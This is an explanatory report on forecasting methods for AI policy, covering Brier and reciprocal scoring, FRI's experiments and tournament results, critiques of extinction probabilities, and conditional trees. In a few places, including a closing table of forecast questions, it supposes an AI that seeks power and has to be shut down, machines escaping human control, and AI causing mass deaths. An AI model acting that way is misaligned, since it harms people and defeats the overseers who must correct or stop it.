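# Forecasting in AI policy: the case made by Philip Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute

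## Why do Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute want forecasts in AI policy?

In the study of human judgment, forecasting means putting a numerical probability on a future event and checking it against what happens. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades studying who forecasts well and why. He co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, and is its chief scientist. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is its research director, and Josh Rosenberg is its chief executive. According to FRI's *About FRI*, its staff assemble panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI progress and nuclear risk, devise methods for outcomes that are hard to forecast, and ask which policies look most promising. They argue that governments should base AI policy partly on explicit probabilities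 from people whose forecasts are later scored.

The case for forecasts rests on a general view of government, which Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) summed up as "Every policy is a prediction" in *A Better Crystal Ball*, an appeal to American officials in *Foreign Affairs*. Officials who impose sanctions on Iran, for example, expect them to slow its nuclear programme. By the same reasoning, a law that makes developers test their AI models before release rests on a guess about how likely an untested model is to do harm. Tetlock and Karger want lawmakers to see that guess as a number.

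### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for future events and the organisers score them once the questions resolve, meaning that the outcomes are known. The questions must be precise. Scoblic and Tetlock describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

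The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Some authors double the figures, so that the scale runs to 2.)

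The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 90% chance and reports 90%, their expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Reporting 80% or 100% instead gives a worse expected score of 0.10. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

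Good scores require calibration, which means that events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Anyone who knows that a tenth of governments fall each year can say 10% for every government and be perfectly calibrated, without identifying which ones are likely to fall. Forecasters call the skill of distinguishing what will happen from what will not "resolution".

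### What the early tournaments found

Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Only 80% of the events they called certain happened.

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsors research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting contest between five research programmes. The questions ranged from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's entry, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its organisers had randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, so they could identify what made the forecasts accurate. Better recruitment, training against common biases, and work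 in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Statistical methods of combining the forecasts added a further 35%.

Each year the organisers also put the top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", in teams of their own. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average, although some of the experts whom the organisers consulted had expected it to, as happens when people win by luck. In the second year, five teams of twelve beat the accuracy goal that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that, across four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, one of which was a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

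The tournament questions typically covered the next six months or year. IARPA wanted rapid feedback, so its question writers chose events that would resolve soon and that looked between 10% and 90% likely beforehand. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that on events three to five years away, even the best forecasters become increasingly hard to distinguish from random guessers. The tournaments showed that some people are reliably better than others at forecasting near-term geopolitics, but left open whether anyone can predict how AI will turn out by the middle of the century.

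### The case for numbers

Tetlock first criticizes ordinary policy debate for its vague language. He and his colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so a speaker who uses the phrase can hardly be wrong. If the event doesn't occur, the speaker can say that it almost did or that it still will. At a June 2026 panel, Tetlock criticized the phrase "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

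Experts have reasons to keep talking like this. Tetlock told the Harvard audience that for a high-status forecaster, "the best they can do is tie", because a good score only confirms the reputation they already have, while a bad one damages it. He gave no figures, but his own research supports this to some extent, since he had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to join the 2005 study.

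Institutions have a similar problem. Intelligence agencies are blamed both for missing real threats and for warning of threats that didn't exist. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call the resulting exchange "accountability ping-pong" and say it rewards symbolic reform. They wanted politicians of both parties to agree in advance on measures of accuracy that were transparent enough to keep either side from suspecting the estimates of political bias. An AI regulator would be in much the same position, because it could be accused of stifling the industry one year and of failing to act before a disaster the next.

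Karger argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a published "reference set of probabilities" from experts and accurate forecasters would give everyone something definite to dispute (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). Speakers at congressional hearings on AI, he said, take for granted that the risks are large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from. He acknowledged that the experts and the forecasters "might both be wrong", but a critic could at least say how far off they were and what they had missed. His model is the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have run since the 1960s, which cover inflation, growth and unemployment and which central banks follow closely.

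The analogy holds better for some AI questions than for others. Users can check an inflation forecast against the official figure within a year or so and learn how far to trust the people who made it. They can do the same with forecasts of AI's benchmark scores or its effect on employment. They cannot check forecasts of human extinction this way, though such forecasts may still show where two people disagree.

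*Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) made the case in *Science*. Tetlock also hopes that scoring forecasts will calm polarised debates, because people make more careful claims when they expect to be publicly judged on them soon. He and his colleagues described this as a suspicion in 2014, and it applies only when the claims will be judged soon.

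### The gap between rigour and relevance

FRI's leaders sharply criticize the forecasting tournaments that made Tetlock's name. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe such tournaments as "misaligned" with the aim of producing forecasts that people could use to prevent a threat to humanity's survival. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are often of doubtful importance, and the most important ones may take decades to resolve, by which time it is too late to act. Scoblic and Tetlock had run into the same problem with questions about China. Good forecasters can estimate the odds that a naval skirmish will kill at least two Americans by the end of December, but policymakers want to know how far China will threaten American interests in the coming decades.

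At the Harvard panel, Karger partly blamed researchers, who he said tend to start from the academic literature when they should start from "questions that policymakers actually care about". He also told the podcast that officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet, and easier to rely on an analyst who can explain the mechanism.

The 2022 plan has four main parts. First, forecasters would answer questions that take a long time to resolve and also predict how other skilled forecasters will answer them, so they can be scored in days. This is called reciprocal scoring. Second, they would build conditional trees, which are branching sets of nearer-term questions that bear on a distant outcome. Third, they would compete to write useful explanations. Fourth, they would estimate how much each of several policies would lower a risk.

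The contest in explanations is designed to keep persuasion honest. A team earns credit when its explanation moves a rival team's forecast towards the truth, and the credit equals the reduction in the rival's squared error. Suppose the rival team moves from 40% to 60% after reading an explanation, and the event happens. Its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, so the team that wrote the explanation earns 0.20. If the event does not happen, that team loses 0.20.

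### Twenty-three million expected lives

To illustrate how much the plan might help, Karger and colleagues imagine a policymaker worried about biological threats. In their example, unbiased forecasters put the chance that such threats will wipe out humanity by 2100 at 10%. With ordinary advice from a trusted expert, the policymaker picks a measure that lowers the risk to 8%, a cut of two percentage points. Each part of the plan then multiplies that cut.

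| Source of advice | Multiplier | Cumulative cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted expert, with no new methods | none | 2.0 points |
| Teams that predict each other's estimates of policy effects | × 1.2 | 2.4 points |
| The most persuasive explanations | × 1.25 | 3.0 points |
| The best conditional trees | × 1.1 | 3.3 points |
| The best forecasts of early indicators | × 1.3 | 4.3 points |

The risk ends at 5.7%, compared with 8% under ordinary advice. With a billion lives at stake, that 2.3-point reduction is worth 23 million expected lives, meaning lives weighted by the probability of saving them.

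The authors stipulate all four multipliers, none of which comes from an experiment, and say that the effect sizes are "guesswork now". They also assume the starting risk, the two-point cut from ordinary advice and a death toll of one billion, although the scenario is extinction, which would kill several times as many. The result changes considerably with these guesses. If the improvement from each part is halved, the gain over ordinary advice drops from 2.3 points to about 1, or 10 million expected lives. Adding the four improvements together instead of compounding them, an alternative the authors mention, gives 17 million. They also warn that a botched part could subtract value. The calculation also depends on the policymaker taking the advice and on there being a policy that can cut the risk by that much. It explains clearly enough why small gains in judgment could matter when the stakes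 are enormous, but it gives no evidence that those gains exist.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to presenting governments with probabilities of extinction through AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from legitimacy, arguing that a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, which a number alone does not provide. Insurers can justify their estimates with records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction through AI have neither comparable past events nor a theory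 to work from, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question how much a forecaster's track record shows about their accuracy on rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an observer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. The numbers are so large because the exaggeration affects only one event in a hundred, and changes the score for those events only slightly. An excellent record on elections and wars therefore cannot settle whether a superforecaster's 1% for an AI catastrophe should be 0.01%, and a government might act very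 differently on the two figures.

The risk theorist Nassim Taleb dismissed superforecasting as a guide to extreme events. In their reply, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to work less well as events become rarer. But they argue that precautions are expensive, that a government cannot take all of them, and that anyone choosing among them is weighing probabilities, whether or not they say so. That is a good reason to make the judgments explicit, though doing so does not make them accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather look for policies that help across the whole range of possible risks.

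The 2022 plan, which predates their essay, contains a more practical answer. Even if forecasts for 2030 turn out to be poor, Karger and colleagues would continue the tournaments, because economists' simulations found that, under a wide range of conditions, policymakers can make do with short-run forecasts as long as they can adjust their decisions when new data arrive. Karger and colleagues calculate a forecast's usefulness by multiplying its accuracy by a measure of how much time it leaves for action. They plot two hypothetical curves, in which usefulness peaks at 5 to 10 years ahead if accuracy falls to 42% of its starting level at nine years, and at 20 to 40 years ahead if it falls only to 73%. They advise relying heavily on forecasts one to three years ahead and treating survival as a series of shorter problems.

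This brings the two camps closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a relevant record. But short-range updating works only if warnings come before the harm and decisions can be reversed, and a government cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

There is also some direct evidence on longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts could be scored in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons,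 with average Brier scores of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists also beat a rule that assigned every country the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

The samples were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters worked in a hurry and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these faults, and say they picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The results are evidence against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. They are weaker evidence that people can forecast AI catastrophe, because a forecaster in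 1988 could study Pakistan's weapons programme and the conduct of earlier nuclear states, while no comparable history exists for machines that escape human control.

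## Can forecasters be scored on questions that may never be answered?

Some of the most important questions in AI policy will take decades to resolve, and others never will. Nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened under a law that Congress did not pass. Forecasts of extinction are also hard to reward, because no one could collect the reward afterwards. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and compares forecasting extinction to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. If the firm pays for accuracy only at the end of the quarter, the employee does best by answering zero, since a bankrupt firm pays nothing.

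FRI addresses this problem with the intersubjective metric, which scores people on how well they predict other people's judgments. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues call such scores "silver-standard" and comparisons with real outcomes "gold-standard", and they want tournaments to use both. They would trust silver-standard scores only where statistical evidence shows that the scores reduce random scatter or systematic error in forecasts, or help to predict things that do resolve. They expect people to forecast the distant future more carefully if they are scored tomorrow rather than in twenty years, but in 2022 they had no data on this.

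### Paying people to predict each other

The main metric of this kind is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams that have no contact with each other. The members of each team research and discuss the question, then submit individual forecasts. The organisers score each forecaster by the squared distance between their forecast and the *other* team's median, and pay larger prizes for smaller errors. If Team B's median for some catastrophe is 4%, a member of Team A who said 5% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who said 10% has a squared error of 0.0036.

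The teams cannot confer, so each forecaster has to guess what the others will answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But other answers can also be Schelling points.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say 500 million, none of them gains by switching, so that is an equilibrium. The same is true if all three say 100 million, or if all three say 0. The organiser cannot tell which equilibrium the group has reached,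 because the right answer is what the organiser is trying to find out.

A few assumptions rule out the lazy equilibria. Anna always works hard. Bob and Charlie know that at least one such person is taking part, though not necessarily who, and the prize is large enough to justify the effort. Everyone also believes that people who research the question properly will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the research and answering 500 million. The last assumption is the strongest. It is plausible for next month's oil price, but much less so for AI catastrophe, where well-informed people study the same arguments and still disagree.

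A more general model gives each forecaster two motives. Let θ be the true value, *f* the person's forecast and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts. The forecaster's utility is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where α is how much the person cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for matching others, and C(e) is the cost of effort *e*. Effort buys a private signal, θᵢ, which is correct on average and has a variance of 1/e, so harder work gives a more precise signal. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the best response:

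f = [α/(α + π)] × E[θ | θᵢ] + [π/(α + π)] × E[f̄ | θᵢ]

The forecaster's report is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. If α is 1 and π is 3, someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects an average forecast of 6% will report 7%. In the model, the two never differ, because each forecaster's only information is an unbiased signal, which is their best guess of both the truth and the average forecast. They therefore report that signal. A bigger prize also makes more effort worthwhile.

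The result changes if forecasters share information. Suppose they have all read the same published estimate, and that a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would give their own research a weight of *w* and the published estimate a weight of 1 − *w*. Under the same utility function, the equilibrium weight on their own research falls to αw/(α + π(1 − w)). With *w* at one half, α at 1 and π at 3, it drops from 50% to 20%, because each forecaster expects the others to rely on the published estimate too. Tripling the prize lowers it to 9%. A forecaster who cared only about the prize would ignore their own research, which is consistent with a 2014 proof by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen that rewards for matching answers elicit only common knowledge. It is therefore important to recruit people who want to be right, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend.

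### The first experiment

In June 2021 the same researchers tried the payment rule on questions that would soon have answers. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, an online panel, and kept 1,284 after applying exclusion rules they had registered in advance. The ten questions were about quantities on 30 June, less than four weeks away, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Central Park and new COVID-19 deaths in India. For each quantity, participants gave a median forecast and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

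The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, which they called the Brier condition, they offered five $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the real outcomes. In the second, they offered the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they awarded the prizes by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The results below are squared errors, so lower figures are better, and they are standardised so that the control group's mean is zero.

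| Group | People | Median error, central forecast only | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, the primary measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the full set of percentiles, the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). Both groups also spent more time than the control group, with medians of about 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring, 41 under Brier scoring and 37 without scoring. A smaller trial nearly a year earlier had also found no significant difference between the two scoring methods, though Karger and colleagues say it was underpowered.

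The experiment is good evidence that people try harder and forecast better when someone scores them against a trusted panel. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring as designed, because the participants were predicting superforecasters and not one another. The instructions described the panel as exceptionally accurate and unusually free of bias. Lehmann argues that participants may have treated the panel as a close substitute for the truth, which gave them more reason to be honest than they would have had with a team of equals. They also had little idea what the panel would predict. The superforecasters' median forecast for new deaths in India was 1,565, while the reciprocal group's was 2,464, close to the Brier group's 2,406. Most participants seem to have simply tried to forecast the outcome. The experiment lasted only a few weeks, so it could not show whether the method works as well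 over decades.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Governments want to know what a policy would change. Forecasters can give them conditional forecasts, which are probabilities or quantities estimated on the assumption that something else happens. For example, a forecaster could estimate American deaths from COVID-19 if the government mandates masks, and again if it does not. Karger and colleagues warn against reading the difference between the two estimates as the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when an outbreak is bad.

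The subtraction can be misleading. In an invented example, a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 80% | 20% |

If forecasters learn that the government has imposed a mandate, they should conclude that the wave is probably severe. Their correct forecast is then 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000 deaths. Without a mandate, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000. An official who subtracted the second from the first would wrongly conclude that the mandate causes 84,000 deaths. A forecast of AI accidents under a strict licensing law could mislead in the same way if legislatures tend to pass such laws after accidents.

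Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then can't infer from the adoption how bad things are. In the example, the forecast with a mandate becomes the average of 360,000 and 180,000, which is 270,000, compared with 300,000 without one. The difference is the true saving of 30,000 lives. The word "immediately" matters because a forecaster asked about a mandate a year from now would have to average over every state the outbreak might be in by then.

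The authors' usual baseline is a forecast for the world as it stands, which includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy anyway, so the difference between the two forecasts understates the policy's effect compared with never adopting it. Organisers can avoid this by adding a third forecast that assumes the policy is never adopted. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues admit that immediate adoption is "an obvious impossibility". Nobody can score a forecast that assumes it against reality, so they turn to reciprocal scoring.

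### Thirteen responses to COVID-19

The second study in the 2021 paper combined the two ideas. In August 2020 the researchers gathered two teams of about a dozen forecasters each, all with excellent records in earlier contests. Over two weeks the forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then under thirteen policy options (eleven single measures and two bundles). They worked alone for the first four days. After that they could see their own team's discussions and median forecasts, but not the other team's.

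The two teams ranked the options in much the same order. The rank correlation between their estimates of lives saved in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with an estimated 48,000 or so lives saved in 2020. The separate estimates for the three measures added up to about 65,000, so the forecasters evidently expected their effects to overlap. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save no lives that year.

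The forecasters were much less accurate about the number of deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. They gave a 5% chance that deaths in 2021 would exceed 300,000, and the country passed that number before the end of September. Forecasters can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still rank the remedies correctly, but their estimates of lives saved presumably depend on how many people they expected to die.

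Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with later research on similar measures. The forecasters expected little from banning only large gatherings, and studies of European regions found the same. The forecasters also ranked contact tracing low, and other work found weak evidence for it. But they thought the stay-at-home order was the best single measure, while several studies found little evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones. They rightly advise caution about all these comparisons, since the policies were never quite the same. They had not registered the analysis in advance, and there was no unscored group, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the agreement came from the payment rule. Lehmann sees it as a demonstration of how to use the method.

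### Shared errors, private knowledge and collusion

Agreement between teams is poor evidence of truth when the organisers pay people to agree and everyone reads the same epidemiological models. The authors rely mainly on recruitment to deal with this. They argue that a forecaster who knows that the other team has a strong record has no reason to expect it to be biased, and so no reason to adjust a forecast towards that bias. This addresses errors that forecasters suspect in one another, but not errors that they all share without noticing, and superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-term questions. The 2022 plan concedes that convergence "is no guarantee of truth" and says that the danger is greater for estimates of policy effects than for contests in explanation, where organisers can eventually check whether an explanation improved anyone's accuracy.

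Private knowledge poses the opposite problem, since a forecaster may know something true and leave it out. Lehmann illustrates this with an older game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language. They reply that large teams make such knowledge less private. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With teams of twelve, as in the COVID-19 study, that chance is 28%. Anyone who finds the article also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. The calculation is less reassuring for AI, where some of the best evidence may be test results that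 only a company's own employees have seen.

Forecasters might also cheat by agreeing on an answer with a friend on the other team and skipping the research. The proposed defences are anonymous membership, monitoring of the discussions, and extra teams or randomly chosen individuals to score people against, which would make a private deal harder to profit from. To discourage laziness, organisers would require regular contributions to the team's discussion and have judges rate the written reasoning. These precautions sound sensible, and some evidence suggests they are needed. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues with a related payment scheme, in which online workers quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than true ones. Workers on a flat fee were more honest. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit because it was very simple, with many repeated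 rounds and nothing to research.

The best evidence on how skilled forecasters behave comes from an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament. Of the 19 people who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average gap between belief and report at 15%. Four people suspected the other team of bias and three thought they had information it lacked, as the critics would predict. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively wrong. The organisers made this shortcut easy by displaying that median on the platform. Hiding the median would remove the temptation but also some of the benefit of working in a team.

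### Reciprocal scoring in the XPT

FRI applied the method to AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. They changed the design so that participants gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, with only the predictions counting towards the reciprocal score. This removed the reason for participants to misreport their own beliefs, but the score then rewarded accuracy in those beliefs only indirectly, through whatever research participants did to predict the others' forecasts.

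In both groups, the people best at predicting others' forecasts tended to be less worried. The table compares the top fifth of each group, by reciprocal score, with the whole group. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
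| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The pattern was even stronger for extinction from any cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that experts in the top fifth put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 32%. The paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' forecasts plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to give the top fifth's low estimates more weight.

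A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 32% will probably overestimate everyone else's forecast and score badly, however well they understand AI. That would explain why the alarmed forecasters scored worst, but not why the top scorers did well, since their own extinction forecasts were lower than either group's median. Hadshar suggests that some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from knowing one another, since they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts.

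Hadshar also mentions evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, which would support the more favourable reading. But the first XPT results give little reason to think that accurate forecasters are less worried about extinction. FRI compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 2025). If high reciprocal scorers are less worried because they are better forecasters in general, the more accurate participants should have been less worried too. However, 38 questions may be too few to show this, and skill at forecasting events in 2024 may have little to do with skill at forecasting those in 2100.

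Later tests have mostly been of proxy scoring, a similar method in which organisers score each person against a combined forecast instead of the actual outcome. In a revised version of the review, Lehmann reports a 2025 experiment on low-probability events by Pavel Atanasov, who co-wrote the 2022 plan, and colleagues. They found that proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than no scoring did, and worked about as well as the Brier score. This is encouraging for AI policy, which is largely concerned with unlikely events. Lehmann calls the original results for reciprocal scoring "very promising", but concludes that the evidence for all these methods is still too sparse and weak to recommend them to governments or businesses.

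When outcomes are expensive but possible to check, Lehmann's review points to a simpler option. Organisers can announce that they will check a random few of the answers and score those in the ordinary way, so forecasters still do best by answering every question honestly. A regulator could do this with forecasts of how AI models will perform in costly safety tests, but not with forecasts of extinction or of what a rejected law would have achieved. For distant risks, the next useful evidence will come in 2030, when more of the XPT's questions resolve and FRI can check whether the people who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts in 2022 were also better at predicting what happened by 2030.

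## How can forecasts show which events matter and which policies would help?

An official who hears that AI has a 3% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100 can't tell from that number what to watch for or what to do. FRI uses conditional trees to connect that outcome to earlier events, so the official can see which events would raise the probability, by how much, and where a policy might lower it.

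### Reading a tree

Someone building a tree starts with the distant outcome, which FRI calls the "ultimate question", and looks for an earlier event that would greatly change the outcome's probability. The tree splits at that event into a yes branch and a no branch, and each branch can split again at a later event. Each probability in the tree is conditional on the answers before it.

In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues give an illustrative tree of forecasting questions about AI. The first question is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a test of programming skill, by 2030. The second is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the ultimate question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. They reason that success on the coding test makes rapid growth more likely, and that the two together point to a more threatening world, so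 the risk is highest if the answer to both of the first two questions is yes.

| AI passes the coding test | Growth exceeds 15% | Chance of this path | Catastrophe on this path | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 22.5% | 20% | 4.50% |
| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 27.5% | 8% | 2.20% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 45% | 1% | 0.45% |

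The contributions add up to an overall probability of 7.4%. The tree also shows how far the forecast should move once the first question is answered, which will happen before 2070. If AI passes the coding test, the probability of catastrophe rises to 13.4%, and if it fails, the probability falls to 1.4%.

### What makes a question informative?

For contrast, Karger and colleagues draw a tree that starts by asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series. The probabilities of growth and catastrophe are the same on both branches, so the baseball result tells a forecaster nothing about AI. They measure this difference with the evidence ratio. For an event A and an outcome X, it is

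Evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average SD)

The numerator is the gap between the forecasters' average probabilities on the two branches. The average SD is the standard deviation of their forecasts within each branch, averaged over the two, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the AI tree the gap is 12 percentage points, so the ratio would be about 4 if the average SD were 3 points and 1.2 if it were 10. The Red Sox question scores zero because its gap is zero. A good question therefore moves forecasts a long way and brings them closer together.

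The formula doesn't account for how likely A is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but the authors suggest its probability is below 0.001%, so a government that watched for it would almost certainly learn nothing. They advise forecasters to look for events that are both informative and reasonably likely.

FRI's later measure, the value of information (VOI), includes that likelihood. It captures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. A standard way to calculate it, which fits the worked figures FRI has published, uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain and highest at 50%. For a probability *p*, entropy is

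H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value of information (VOI) of a question is the entropy of the current forecast minus the entropy the forecaster expects after learning the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, their forecast of catastrophe will drop to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The current entropy is 0.811, and the expected entropy afterwards is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769. The VOI is 0.042, or about 5% of the 0.811 that the forecaster would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. FRI reports most of its results as a percentage of this maximum.

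The coding question in the illustrative tree scores about 11% by the same calculation. It would score less today, because AI models now program so well that few forecasters would still give it even odds, and people learn little from an answer they already expect.

### Nine times as informative as what?

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts could produce better questions than the ones already popular online. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events with at least a 10% chance that would shift that estimate considerably. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said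 how their forecast of extinction would change depending on whether it happened.

The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The table lists the five best.

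| Event | Deadline | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI deprives many people of basic rights or services | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

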